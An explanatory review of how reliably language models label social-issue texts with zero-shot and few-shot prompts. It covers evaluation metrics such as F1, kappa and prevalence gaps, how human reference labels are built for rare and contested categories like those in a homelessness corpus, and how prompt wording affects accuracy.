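# Zero-shot and few-shot prompting of language models to label text on social issues: how reliable each is, category by category

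## What zero-shot and few-shot labelling are, and how accuracy is measured

Zero-shot and few-shot prompting are two ways to get a large language model to sort texts into categories. In zero-shot prompting, the researcher gives the model only instructions and category definitions. Few-shot prompting adds a few example texts with their correct labels. Social scientists use both methods to label posts, speeches and news articles on subjects such as immigration, policing or homelessness, often when there are too many for people to read.

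Social scientists were labelling text by hand long before language models existed. They call this coding, and they assign each text to categories using a codebook, a document that defines every category and gives rules for difficult cases. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) includes the codebook used for tweets about content moderation, the screening of users' posts by online platforms. A tweet about a platform's rules counts as relevant. A tweet by Donald Trump that Twitter has marked as "disputed" does not, because it is an example of moderation but does not discuss it. A coder given only the word "relevant" could easily decide the other way. Trained coders usually label the same texts independently. Their labels, often combined by majority vote, become the reference labels against which researchers score a model.

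### One post, two prompts

Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025), in *Not in My Backyard*, sorted talk about homelessness into 16 categories. Three of those categories, with reworded definitions, are enough to label an invented post about a proposed shelter. A zero-shot prompt might read:

```
Label the post below. List every category that applies, or write "none".

The category "not in my backyard" covers opposition to a shelter or service for homeless people near the writer's home. "Solutions" covers discussion of a specific plan, service or act of charity. "Rhetorical question" covers questions asked to make a point rather than to get an answer.

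Post: "Another shelter, two blocks from the school. Did anyone ask
the parents?"
Categories:
```

The few-shot version keeps all of this and puts two labelled examples, also invented, in front of the post:

```
[the same instruction and the same three definitions]

Post: "The church on Fifth Street opens 40 winter beds on Monday."
Categories: solutions

Post: "Help them, sure, but why is it always our side of town?"
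Categories: not in my backyard; rhetorical question

Post: "Another shelter, two blocks from the school. Did anyone ask
the parents?"
Categories:
```

In both cases the model continues the text after the last "Categories:", and a short script turns the answer into a yes or no for each category. The examples set the format of the answer. The one about "our side of town" also shows that reluctantly accepting a shelter counts as opposition, which the definitions don't specify.

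Neither zero-shot nor few-shot prompting changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so researchers have to include the few-shot examples in the prompt again with every new text. Fine-tuning does change the weights, by continuing the training on labelled texts, typically thousands of them. Even without examples, a model has a prior from its training, which is a set of built-in assumptions about what a category means and how often it occurs. The phrase "not in my backyard", for instance, appears many times in the training text.

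Real prompts are longer. Karr and colleagues first told the model to act as an expert in social behaviour, then gave a one-line definition of each category, specified the exact layout of the answer and asked for a brief reason. In their few-shot version, they added five examples on which the human coders had agreed. Researchers also call examples "demonstrations" or "shots", and few-shot prompting "in-context learning".

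### One label or several

Some tasks allow exactly one answer per text. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a single tweet by a politician and asked which of two parties the politician belonged to. In a task like this, each wrong label produces two errors, because it puts the text in the wrong category and leaves it out of the right one.

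Texts about social issues seldom fit a single category. Karr and colleagues treat each text as 16 separate yes-or-no decisions, so one post can be labelled as expressing an opinion, stereotyping homeless people and opposing a shelter. A model can therefore over-tag a category, assigning it more often than it appears in the reference labels, or under-tag it, assigning it less often, without changing its labels for the other 15.

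Scores for tasks with several labels are also harder to interpret. In *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, Lin and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4 code New York Times articles about protests with zero-shot prompts. It was right 84% of the time on whether an article mentioned police at the event, a yes-or-no question. When it could name up to four protest activities, it was right 55% of the time. Lin and Zhang counted an answer as correct if it included every activity on the human coders' list. That 55% is generous because the rule did not penalise superfluous activities.

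### The measures

For a single category, every text falls into one of four groups. It is a true positive (TP) if the model and the reference labels both assign the category, a false positive (FP) if only the model does, a false negative (FN) if only the reference labels do, and a true negative (TN) if neither does. With N texts in all:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / N
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
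- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- prevalence gap = (TP + FP) / N − (TP + FN) / N = (FP − FN) / N

Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the model labels positive. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. Precision of 1.0 and recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.55. Prevalence is the share of texts labelled with a category. The prevalence gap, which Karr and colleagues report in percentage points alongside F1, is the prevalence in the model's labels minus the prevalence in the reference labels.

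Cohen's kappa starts from a different worry, that two labellers will agree on many texts by luck. Its formula is κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae), where Ao is the share of texts on which they agree and Ae the share on which chance alone would make them agree, given how often each one uses each category. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case with 100 utterances that two coders sort into statements and requests for information. The coders agree on 70. One of them uses "statement" for 30 utterances and the other for 40, so chance would produce agreement of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. (Rare categories give it trouble, which is a matter for the making of reference labels.)

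In an invented example, three models label 1,000 texts, of which 30, or 3%, oppose a local shelter. That share is close to the one in Karr and colleagues' human-labelled set, where "not in my backyard" applies to 2.5% of texts.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| False positives | 0 | 20 | 75 |
| False negatives | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| True negatives | 970 | 950 | 895 |
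| Accuracy | 97% | 96% | 92% |
| Precision | undefined | 33% | 25% |
| Recall | 0% | 33% | 83% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Prevalence gap (points) | −3.0 | 0.0 | +7.0 |

Accuracy is close to useless for rare categories. Model A never assigns the category, so it misses all 30 texts that belong to it. It still has the highest accuracy of the three models, 97%, because it correctly answers "no" for the other 970 of the 1,000 texts.

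Model B's labels give the correct prevalence, 3%, even though two thirds of its positive labels are wrong, because its 20 false alarms and 20 misses cancel. A model that missed all 30 true cases and tagged 30 wrong texts would also have a prevalence gap of zero, with 94% accuracy. A small prevalence gap is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises the category at all. F1, in turn, doesn't show whether the prevalence is right. Model C has the highest F1 and kappa of the three, but its labels would put opposition to the shelter at 10% of the texts, more than three times the true figure, so an evaluation needs the prevalence gap as well as F1 or kappa.

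Researchers can combine results from many categories into one score with macro-F1 or micro-F1. Macro-F1 is the plain mean of the categories' F1 scores. Micro-F1 adds up the counts over all categories first, and equals 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN). Suppose a model gives the same labels as Model B for the rare category. It also labels a common category that applies to 800 texts, with 720 true positives, 80 false positives and 80 false negatives. Its F1 score is 0.33 for the rare category and 0.90 for the common one. Macro-F1 is 0.62, but micro-F1 is 0.88 because the common category supplies nearly all the counts.

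Macro-F1 is the better guide to performance on rare categories, but it is also less stable. In the human-labelled set of Karr and colleagues, the category "racist" has five positive texts and "provide a fact or claim" has 1,416, yet each counts for one sixteenth of the average. The score also depends on how a paper calculates it. For two-way tasks, some researchers, including Törnberg, average the F1 of both answers. On the shelter category, counting "no" as a class in this way would give Model A a score of 0.49, even though it found no cases.

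### Three meanings of "reliable"

When researchers call a model's labels reliable, they may mean that the labels match those of human coders, that the model gives the same answer when asked again, or that the labels are good enough for the estimate they need to make. Labels can have one of these properties without the others.

F1 and kappa, when computed against reference labels, measure how closely a model matches human coders, so the result is only as reliable as the coders' labels. Artstein and Poesio point out that coders must agree before a coding scheme can be shown to capture the truth, but that their agreement doesn't guarantee it, since two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. A model that shares their prejudice will get a higher score.

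Repetition matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The textbook chapter *Reliability and Validity* follows the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff in ranking stability as the weakest form of reliability, below agreement among independent coders. Stability means that the same coder gives the same codes again, as Model A would every time. Gilardi and colleagues report "intercoder agreement" of 91% for ChatGPT at its default temperature and 97% at a lower one, against 79% for their trained annotators. However, the ChatGPT figures compare two runs of one model, while the human figure compares two different people. A fair human counterpart would be one annotator coding the same tweets twice.

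Stability is still worth checking because it varies by task within a single model. Lin and Zhang ran the same prompt 25 times on 200 articles and computed the intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency that equals 1 when the runs agree perfectly. It was 0.93 for police presence. For protest size, measured on a six-step scale, it was 0.52, so a second run would have given a noticeably different dataset.

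Whether a model's labels are good enough for research depends on what the researcher wants to know, which is rarely the label of any one post. Suppose that half of Model B's 1,000 texts are Reddit posts and half are council speeches, with 15 true cases in each half. If all 20 false alarms and 8 of the misses are Reddit posts, and the other 12 misses are council speeches, Model B labels 27 Reddit posts and 3 council speeches as cases. Its estimate of overall prevalence is still exactly right, but it finds nine times as many cases on Reddit as in the council speeches when the true numbers are equal.

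Model C might be better for some purposes. If its error rates held steady while true opposition doubled from 3% to 6%, its estimate would rise from 10.0% to 12.3%. Both estimates are far too high, but the increase between them is about three quarters of the true increase. A researcher would have to test whether error rates do hold steady across years or sources.

### The early studies

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) set out zero-shot and few-shot prompting in their now familiar form. Its few-shot example, reprinted in *The Prompt Report* (2024), consists of an instruction to translate English into French, three translated word pairs, and the word "cheese" for the model to translate. Fine-tuning was then the normal way to fit a model to a task. Brown and colleagues claimed that a large enough model, their GPT-3, could sometimes rival fine-tuned systems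 using only examples in the prompt, usually 10 to 100. On a trivia test, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, the advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompting grew with model size. These were general tests of language and reasoning, which are very different from applying a researcher's codebook.

Gilardi and colleagues applied zero-shot prompting to that kind of work in 2023. They gave the same codebook to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and to crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, using samples totalling 6,183 tweets and news articles. ChatGPT's accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers', at less than a third of a cent per label. Outperforming a cheap alternative does not show that the labels were good. On the simplest task, deciding whether a text was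 relevant, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 59% to 83% depending on the sample. The researchers measured accuracy only on texts where both trained annotators had agreed, which excluded the contested cases. They attributed the 59% partly to the lack of examples in the prompt and left few-shot prompting to later work.

Törnberg compared GPT-4 with experts as well as crowd workers. GPT-4 named the right party for 93.4% of 500 tweets by US politicians. The majority vote of three researchers with doctorates was right for 86.0%, and the most common answer of ten crowd workers was right for 85.4%. A strength of the design is that a politician's party is a matter of record, so the model could outscore the human coders instead of only matching them. The task is also easy to score because it has two equally common options, one correct answer and no codebook definitions to follow. Törnberg notes that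 accuracy is a poor measure when categories are unbalanced and that the result may not apply to other tasks.

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test of the period in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, covering 13 models and 25 benchmarks, 20 of them classification tasks. They averaged each zero-shot score over five wordings of the prompt. They also computed kappa between the best model and the human labels for 17 tasks, and found that it was 0.40 to 0.65 on eight and poor on five. The models did best where a category has an objective answer or an everyday meaning, as with misinformation or emotions like anger. For misinformation, kappa was 0.55, slightly above the 0.51 between human coders. The models did badly on some expert schemes with specialised meanings, such as degrees of empathy in online mental-health conversations, where kappa was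 0.04. Smaller fine-tuned models still scored higher on most tasks.

Ziems and colleagues also tried three and five examples, on six sizes of Google's open FLAN models, and called the gains "spotty and inconsistent". On misinformation, the largest model scored a macro-F1 of 77.4 with no examples, 53.7 with three and 76.4 with five. On figurative language, the second-largest model rose from 53.2 with no examples to 66.2 with five. They did no further work on the few-shot prompts, so we can learn little from these results about what well-chosen examples can do. All these models are several generations old. Later sections cover newer evidence, including a 2026 rerun of the Ziems tasks.

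## Making human reference labels for rare and contested categories

A comparison of prompts can't be more reliable than the human labels it uses. Suppose 25 of 1,000 posts oppose a local shelter, but the coders miss 5 of them and tag 10 others by mistake. A model that labels all 1,000 posts correctly will agree with the coders on only 20 positives, and its F1 will be 2 × 20 / (2 × 20 + 5 + 10), or 0.73. A model that copies the coders' 15 mistakes will score 1.0. If 500 posts had opposed the shelter, the same number of mistakes would have lowered the perfect model's F1 only to 0.985.

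*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reports label error rates of 6% to 21% in existing datasets and estimates that models' actual performance may be up to 15% higher than their published scores.

Rarity and disagreement are separate problems. A rare category has too few positive texts for precise measurement, even if every label is right, and the remedy is to label more texts. If coders dispute a category's boundaries, the remedy is a clearer definition, more coders per text, or a decision about whose view should count, because labeling more texts won't resolve the dispute.

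### The homelessness corpus and its coders

Karr and colleagues collected 50,087 texts about homelessness in ten US cities from Reddit, X, news articles and council meetings, dating from 2015 to 2025. They searched for 11 terms, such as "homeless", "affordable housing" and "soup kitchen". They drew up to 50 texts from each combination of city and source for human labelling, 1,698 in all.

Three coders, a mix of graduate researchers and non-profit staff with experience of homelessness policy, labelled every text. Two organisations in South Bend, Indiana, helped to train them. The coders studied a guide, practised on about 20 texts per source and went over hard cases with experts. They then worked independently and did not settle disagreements by discussion. A text belongs to a category if at least two of the three coders put it there.

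Of the 1,698 texts, 5 are positive for "racist", and the coders were unanimous on 97%. For "solutions", 678 are positive, and the coders split on 57%. People can reasonably differ over when a passing remark becomes a discussion of a specific solution. "Provide a fact or claim" has a similar problem. When a council speaker suggested that a bathhouse would be productive in parts of the city, two coders counted this as a claim and one did not.

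The coders' 97% unanimity on "racist" comes almost entirely from the 1,651 texts that none of them tagged. Of the 47 texts that anyone tagged, 3 were tagged by all three coders, 2 by two coders, and 42 by only one. Karr and colleagues take the 97% as evidence that the category is rare but not ambiguous, but these counts don't support the claim that it is unambiguous.

### Why agreement can be 98% and kappa 0.19

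Three coders form three pairs. All three pairs agree on a unanimous text, and only one agrees on a split text. For "racist", the share of agreeing pairs is (3 × 1,654 + 44) / (3 × 1,698) = 5,006 / 5,094, or 98.3%.

Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, set out a pooled version for tasks with several labels. It uses p, the share of positive votes among all votes, and takes chance agreement on a category to be p² + (1 − p)². The coders cast 9 + 4 + 42 = 55 positive votes for "racist" out of 5,094, so p is 0.0108 and chance agreement is 0.9786. Kappa is then (0.9827 − 0.9786) / (1 − 0.9786), or about 0.19. (Karr and colleagues report 0.10, but that is a category-level mean and not one calculation over all the votes.)

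This combination of high agreement and low kappa is known as the kappa paradox. It is easier to understand when pooled kappa for a yes-or-no category is written as (P − p) / (1 − p), where p is the base rate and P is the positive agreement. P is the chance that a second coder assigned the category to a text, given that a first coder did. It is also the F1 that one coder would score against another. For "racist", P is 0.20, so a second coder confirms the label only one time in five, although this is far higher than the base rate of 0.01.

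The same calculation for four of the categories gives:

| Category | Texts with 3 / 2 / 1 / 0 votes | Pairwise agreement | Positive agreement | Pooled kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist | 3 / 2 / 42 / 1,651 | 98% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Not in my backyard | 4 / 38 / 135 / 1,521 | 93% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Rhetorical question | 53 / 95 / 75 / 1,475 | 93% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Solutions | 205 / 472 / 498 / 522 | 62% | 0.53 | 0.21 |

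(The published vote counts for "solutions" leave out one text.)

"Not in my backyard" and "rhetorical question" have the same pairwise agreement, but coders confirm each other's "rhetorical question" labels almost three times as often. Kappa reflects this difference. However, kappa is nearly the same for "racist" and "solutions", even though their problems are largely different. Kappa is low for "solutions" because a second coder's chance of assigning the label rises only from 40% to 53% when a first coder has assigned it. The estimate for "racist" is also fragile, since kappa would have been 0.28 if two of the 42 texts with a single vote had received three votes.

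Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, argue for a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p). Another alternative, PABAK, fixes it at 0.5. For "racist", AC1 is 0.98 and PABAK is 0.97, but three coders who tagged 1.08% of texts completely at random would be expected to score about as high, with an AC1 of 0.98 and a PABAK of 0.96. Menzner and Leidner warn of this weakness and advise researchers to choose a coefficient before seeing the results and to look at each category's prevalence and positive agreement alongside it.

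*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) summarises the dispute over whether kappa is to blame for low scores when nearly all the cases are alike. Gwet objects that kappa's correction for chance treats every rating as a random guess. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve in such samples. Their reply fits the homelessness labels well, because 55 votes are too few to give good evidence about how coders recognise racism, whichever formula is used.

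Comparing coders with the majority label can make them look more reliable than they are. Karr and colleagues also computed kappa between a random coder and the majority label, and for "racist" on Reddit it was 0.53. Each coder supplies one of the three votes behind that majority, so part of the agreement comes from comparing the coder's label with itself.

### How many positive texts are enough

Recall depends only on the positive texts, so their number limits how precisely anyone can measure it. Suppose a model finds about 60% of them. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula, are:

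| Category | Positives found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Racist | 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |
| Not in my backyard | 25 of 42 | 44% to 73% |
| Harmful generalisation | 71 of 118 | 51% to 69% |

With five positives, a model that misses most racist texts could easily get the same score as one that finds nearly all of them. The textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, hides this uncertainty. If a model finds all five, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's interval runs from 57% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes this zero-width interval as one of several failures of the textbook formula on small samples. For yes-or-no data, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Wilson's interval after tests on simulated and real evaluations.

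To measure a recall near 50% to within 10 points either way, a researcher needs about 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 96 positives. Finding that many for "not in my backyard", which has a prevalence of 2.5%, means labelling about 3,840 random texts, more than twice as many as Karr and colleagues had. For "racist", it would mean labelling more than 32,000.

Estimating prevalence takes far fewer labeled texts than estimating recall. Karr and colleagues suggest that cities using their system check about 200 texts at a time, which would include some 10 positives for a category with 5% prevalence. That is enough to estimate prevalence to within a few points but too few to estimate recall, because if the model finds 6 of the 10 positives, the interval for recall runs from 31% to 83%. The number needed for precision falls somewhere in between. It depends on how many texts the model tags, and a model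 that over-tags a category provides plenty to check.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much labelling it takes to find rare content by random sampling. Three coders labelled each of 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average 0.7% were hateful, so 720,000 individual judgements yielded roughly 1,700 hateful tweets.

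### Finding rare texts without spoiling the sample

Researchers can label fewer texts by oversampling those most likely to be positive and recording each text's chance of selection. Suppose a corpus of 50,000 texts contains 1,250 that oppose a shelter, or 2.5%. A keyword list flags 5,000 texts, including 1,000 of the positives. The researcher draws 500 of the flagged texts, a one-in-ten chance, and 900 of the other 45,000, a one-in-fifty chance. On average, coders will find 100 positives among the 500 flagged texts and 5 among the 900 others.

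In the raw sample, 105 of 1,400 texts are positive, or 7.5%. To recover the rate in the full corpus, the researcher counts each flagged text as 10 and each unflagged text as 50. That gives 100 × 10 + 5 × 50 = 1,250 positives, which is 2.5% of the corpus. The unequal weights reduce precision, so the 105 positives give about as much precision as 69 from a simple random sample. A simple random sample of 1,400 texts would have contained only 35 positives.

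If the coders read only flagged texts, as they do when researchers filter by keyword, this correction is impossible. The unflagged texts have no chance of selection, and no weight can stand in for them. Say the model finds 90 of the 100 positives that contain a keyword, but only 1 of the 5 that don't. The filtered sample puts its recall at 90%, while the weighted estimate for the whole corpus is (90 × 10 + 1 × 50) / 1,250, or 76%. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, make known selection probabilities that stay above zero a baseline assumption for correcting estimates with human labels. (The section on using the labels in research explains the correction.)

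Keyword lists also change which positives enter a dataset. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) measures a dataset's coverage of hateful posts that lack a given list of hate words. A dataset selected with that list scores zero. *NaijaHate* (2024) compared two ways of finding hateful Nigerian tweets for training. The keyword-based sample was 31% hateful. The sample selected with a model's help was 25% hateful, but its vocabulary was more varied and closer to that of random tweets.

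Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available hate speech detectors, including two language models with zero-shot prompts, on the usual academic datasets and on random tweets. Average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. It fell partly because hateful posts are rarer among random tweets. A detector that finds 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others has a precision of 87% when 30% of posts are hateful, but only 10% when 0.7% are.

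A sample that draws equally from sources of different sizes needs weights to estimate how common a category is in the whole corpus. Karr and colleagues' corpus has 14,777 Reddit comments from San Francisco and 102 from Fayetteville. They drew 50 from each, so a San Francisco comment had about one chance in 296 of selection and a Fayetteville comment about one in two. The 2.5% for "not in my backyard" is therefore its share of the labelled set, and its share of the whole corpus may be quite different.

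### Letting a model suggest the labels

Another shortcut is to show coders a model's labels and ask them to correct the mistakes. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in an experiment with 410 crowd workers, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, using 20 categories. Some worked unaided, while others saw zero-shot suggestions from GPT-4.

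GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against the majority labels of the unaided workers and an F1 of 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as text, although its own labels were the same in both cases. One rare category, basing vaccine decisions on data, grew from 4 excerpts to 19. Full agreement between the workers' labels and GPT-4's suggestions also rose, from 8% to as much as 38%, so a researcher who relied on agreement between coders would have thought the assisted labels were better. The suggestions didn't save time, although the assisted workers had one extra question to answer.

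Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers may be easier to sway than trained coders. But showing coders model output is especially risky when the study compares prompts, because coders who see the output of a zero-shot prompt will produce labels that favour that prompt over any few-shot version.

### How many votes make a label

The number of coders' votes required for a human label can determine whether models appear to over-tag or under-tag a category. Karr and colleagues combined the zero-shot labels of six models by majority and compared them with human labels on Reddit. When a human label required two coders' votes, the models over-tagged "not in my backyard" by 10.9 percentage points. When it required only one, they under-tagged it by 5.3 points. The models' labels were the same in both comparisons, but the human prevalence was 16.2 points higher under the looser rule.

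Of the 1,698 texts, 177 are labeled "not in my backyard" if one of three votes is enough, 42 if two are required and 4 if all three are. Schroeder and colleagues found a similar drop with five unaided workers per text. The overlap between GPT-4's labels and the workers' fell from 40% when three votes were required to 24% with four and 8% with five.

Majority voting clearly helps with rare categories by filtering out slips. Suppose each of three coders wrongly tags 1% of texts, independently of the others. If one vote is enough to assign a label, these slips alone add almost 3 percentage points of false prevalence, more than the prevalence of "not in my backyard" under majority voting. If two votes are required, they add about 0.03 points. But majority voting also discards sound judgements that only one coder made, such as spotting a coded phrase that the others didn't know.

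The number of annotator votes required to assign a label should depend on the research question. A city that wants to find every post a reader might take as opposition could require one vote, but an estimate of how common opposition is should require at least two. Researchers should choose the rule before they see any model's results, and report results under both rules.

### Whose judgement the labels represent

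Coders bring their own views to a text. The coders for the homelessness corpus learned their categories from organisations that help homeless people, one of which provides housing. A resident who objects to a shelter might apply the "not in my backyard" category to different texts. A model that matches such labels well may therefore be matching one group's judgement.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' labels agree more with some groups of coders than with others. The researchers used four English datasets that record who each coder was: two on toxic comments, one on offensive comments and one on the politeness of emails. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash each labelled the texts with three zero-shot prompts, giving 75,223 labels. The researchers compared these with every coder's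 label instead of a majority vote.

They then used logistic regression to predict whether a model and a coder would agree. The predictors were the coder's gender, race and education, the prompt, and how much the coders disagreed about the text. They measured disagreement as normalised entropy, −Σ p log p / log n, where p is the share of coders choosing a label and n is the number of possible labels. With two labels, the entropy is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.47 when coders split nine to one and 1 when they split evenly.

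Which groups the models agreed with more depended on the dataset. They agreed more with white coders on offensiveness and politeness, but less with them on one of the toxicity datasets. Within a dataset, the three models generally agreed more with the same groups, which suggests that the texts or the pool of coders caused the differences. The differences were small, with probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group. Disagreement among the coders was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model matched a given coder, and the more the coders disagreed, the less often it did.

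That last result is partly unavoidable, because when coders split evenly on a yes-or-no question, any answer a model gives can agree with only half of them. The design also reduces race to white and non-white, so it could miss a poor match with one particular minority. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern, but they acknowledge that four datasets and three models aren't enough to settle the question.

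Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with older models. They told each model to answer as a diverse set of crowd workers would, and varied the settings that control randomness. Of the five models, ChatGPT matched the majority label most often and the minority label least often, but one result largely follows from the other because a single label can't match both. A more informative result is that ChatGPT's repeated answers varied less than the coders' did. On some texts that divided people, it gave the same label all five times.

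The two studies are compatible because people who hold the minority view of a text may come from every demographic group. A model can therefore agree equally often with men and women, or with white and non-white coders, and still leave out the minority view each time.

### Keeping the disagreement

Many researchers now argue that datasets should preserve coders' disagreement instead of reducing it to a majority vote. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites evidence from one language task that disagreement persists as researchers collect more ratings, which random error alone would not explain. According to *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), majority labels on subjects such as hate speech can build one group's view into how models are both trained and scored.

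Researchers can instead score a model against the whole distribution of labels, not just the majority vote. If 60% of coders call a post demeaning and a model puts the probability at 90%, the Manhattan distance between the two distributions is |0.6 − 0.9| + |0.4 − 0.1| = 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 2. Under a majority vote, the model would count as right. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of this approach, which considers several perspectives only when people label the data, from a strong form, in which the model's output also reflects them.

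The main objection to preserving disagreement is that not all of it reflects differences of perspective. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists unclear guidelines and careless work as causes, along with ambiguous texts and coders' differing backgrounds. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) also notes that some variation is error by coders who misread the text or the task. Preserving these errors would reward a model for reproducing them.

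Dell and Rambachan go further and use "ground truth" to mean only the careful application of a stated definition. They treat any remaining disagreement as a sign of where the definition or procedure may need refining. Tonneau and colleagues took a similar approach, giving coders extensive guidelines to follow strictly and repeating the training rounds until agreement reached a set threshold. All three coders then agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but most tweets were harmless, so this figure is open to the same doubt as the 97% for "racist".

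Labelers may disagree because a definition is unclear or because they see a post differently, depending on the category. Disagreement over "solutions" seems to come from the definition, because a rule about what counts as specific could settle many of the split votes. A stricter rule would also raise agreement on whether a post demeans homeless people, but partly by imposing one answer on people who see the post differently.

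For a rare category, three votes can't show whether a disagreement comes from a slip or from people reading the text differently. One positive vote out of three is compatible with anything from 6% to 79% of similar coders agreeing. If each coder had wrongly tagged fewer than one text in a hundred as racist, those errors could explain all 42 texts with a single vote. Adding coders on a few texts would help more than adding texts. Ten new coders could read the 47 texts that anyone tagged, mixed with some untagged ones so that the coders can't tell which were tagged. Those 47 texts would take 470 readings, compared with 5,094 for the original set. If none of the ten tags a text, the original vote was probably a slip, and if three or four do, people do read that text differently.

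## Writing the instructions: what models achieve without examples

The people who coded the homelessness corpus had a guide, practice texts and experts to consult on hard cases. A zero-shot model has only the prompt, so the instructions have to answer questions that coders would normally raise during training.

### The parts of a prompt

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, propose a codebook layout that both people and models can use. Each category has the exact label the model should return, a short definition, clarifications about what else belongs, and negative clarifications about what does not. (The layout also has room for examples, which would make the prompt few-shot.) A general instruction comes before the categories, and a reminder of the permitted answers comes after the text. An invented entry for the shelter category might look like this:

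```
Label: NOT_IN_MY_BACKYARD
Definition: The writer opposes a shelter or service for homeless
people near the writer's home.
Include: Posts that accept the need for a shelter but want it elsewhere.
Exclude: Complaints about cost or management that would apply wherever
the shelter stood.
```

Researchers need these rules because a label's everyday meaning rarely matches the codebook's. Halterman and Keith give the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records demonstrations in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, but CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, excludes them. A model given only the word "protest" would label these rallies the same way for both projects, so the labels would be wrong for at least one.

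A model given the full codebook may still not follow it. Halterman and Keith tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, on three political science codebooks. They found that the models had limited ability to follow the codebooks without examples, and that fine-tuning improved performance by up to 55%. Researchers can check for this problem by replacing a category's name with a neutral code, such as "category 7", and labelling the same texts again. If many labels change, the model was relying more on the name than on the definition.

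The list of permitted answers also affects how a model interprets each one. One of the codebooks has separate categories for assassinations and assassinations by drone. A model given only the definition of "assassination" could reasonably put a drone strike in that category. In preliminary trials, Halterman and Keith found no gain in accuracy from asking about one category at a time.

### What definitions and formats change

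*Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) tested every combination of four prompt features, collecting 362,928 labels from three models. The table shows how each feature changed the accuracy of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), in percentage points, averaged over the other features.

| Change to the prompt | Toxicity | Sentiment | Rumour stance | News frames |
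|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add definitions | +3.7 | not tested | −0.3 | +14.6 |
| Ask for a score for each label | −5.4 | −10.5 | −16.4 | −14.2 |
| Ask for an explanation | −0.1 | −9.9 | +4.1 | −12.1 |
| Cut the wording by about half | −4.2 | +3.5 | −3.4 | −5.5 |

Definitions helped most with news frames, the nine angles from which headlines presented gun violence. But Mu, Wu and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification* that detailed prompts were unnecessary with the same generation of ChatGPT. The findings may differ because Mu and colleagues used categories with everyday meanings, such as complaints, bragging and sarcasm, while a news frame is a researcher's concept.

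Mu and colleagues also replaced label names with synonyms, such as "toxic" or "abusive" for "offensive". They found that accuracy and F1 could vary by more than 10% between prompting strategies, and that combining the answers from several synonyms could make the labelling more accurate and stable.

Asking a model to explain its labels can change a study's results as well as its accuracy. ChatGPT labelled 20% of film reviews as neutral when it gave only a label and 54% when it also had to explain its answer. Human coders labelled 18% as neutral.

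Accuracy figures can also hide missing answers. Google's PaLM 2 was 76% accurate on news frames with definitions in the prompt and 62% accurate without them. But Atreja and colleagues measured accuracy only on usable answers, and PaLM 2 gave these for fewer than 1% of the headlines with definitions, compared with 40% without them. The apparent improvement therefore comes from a handful of headlines.

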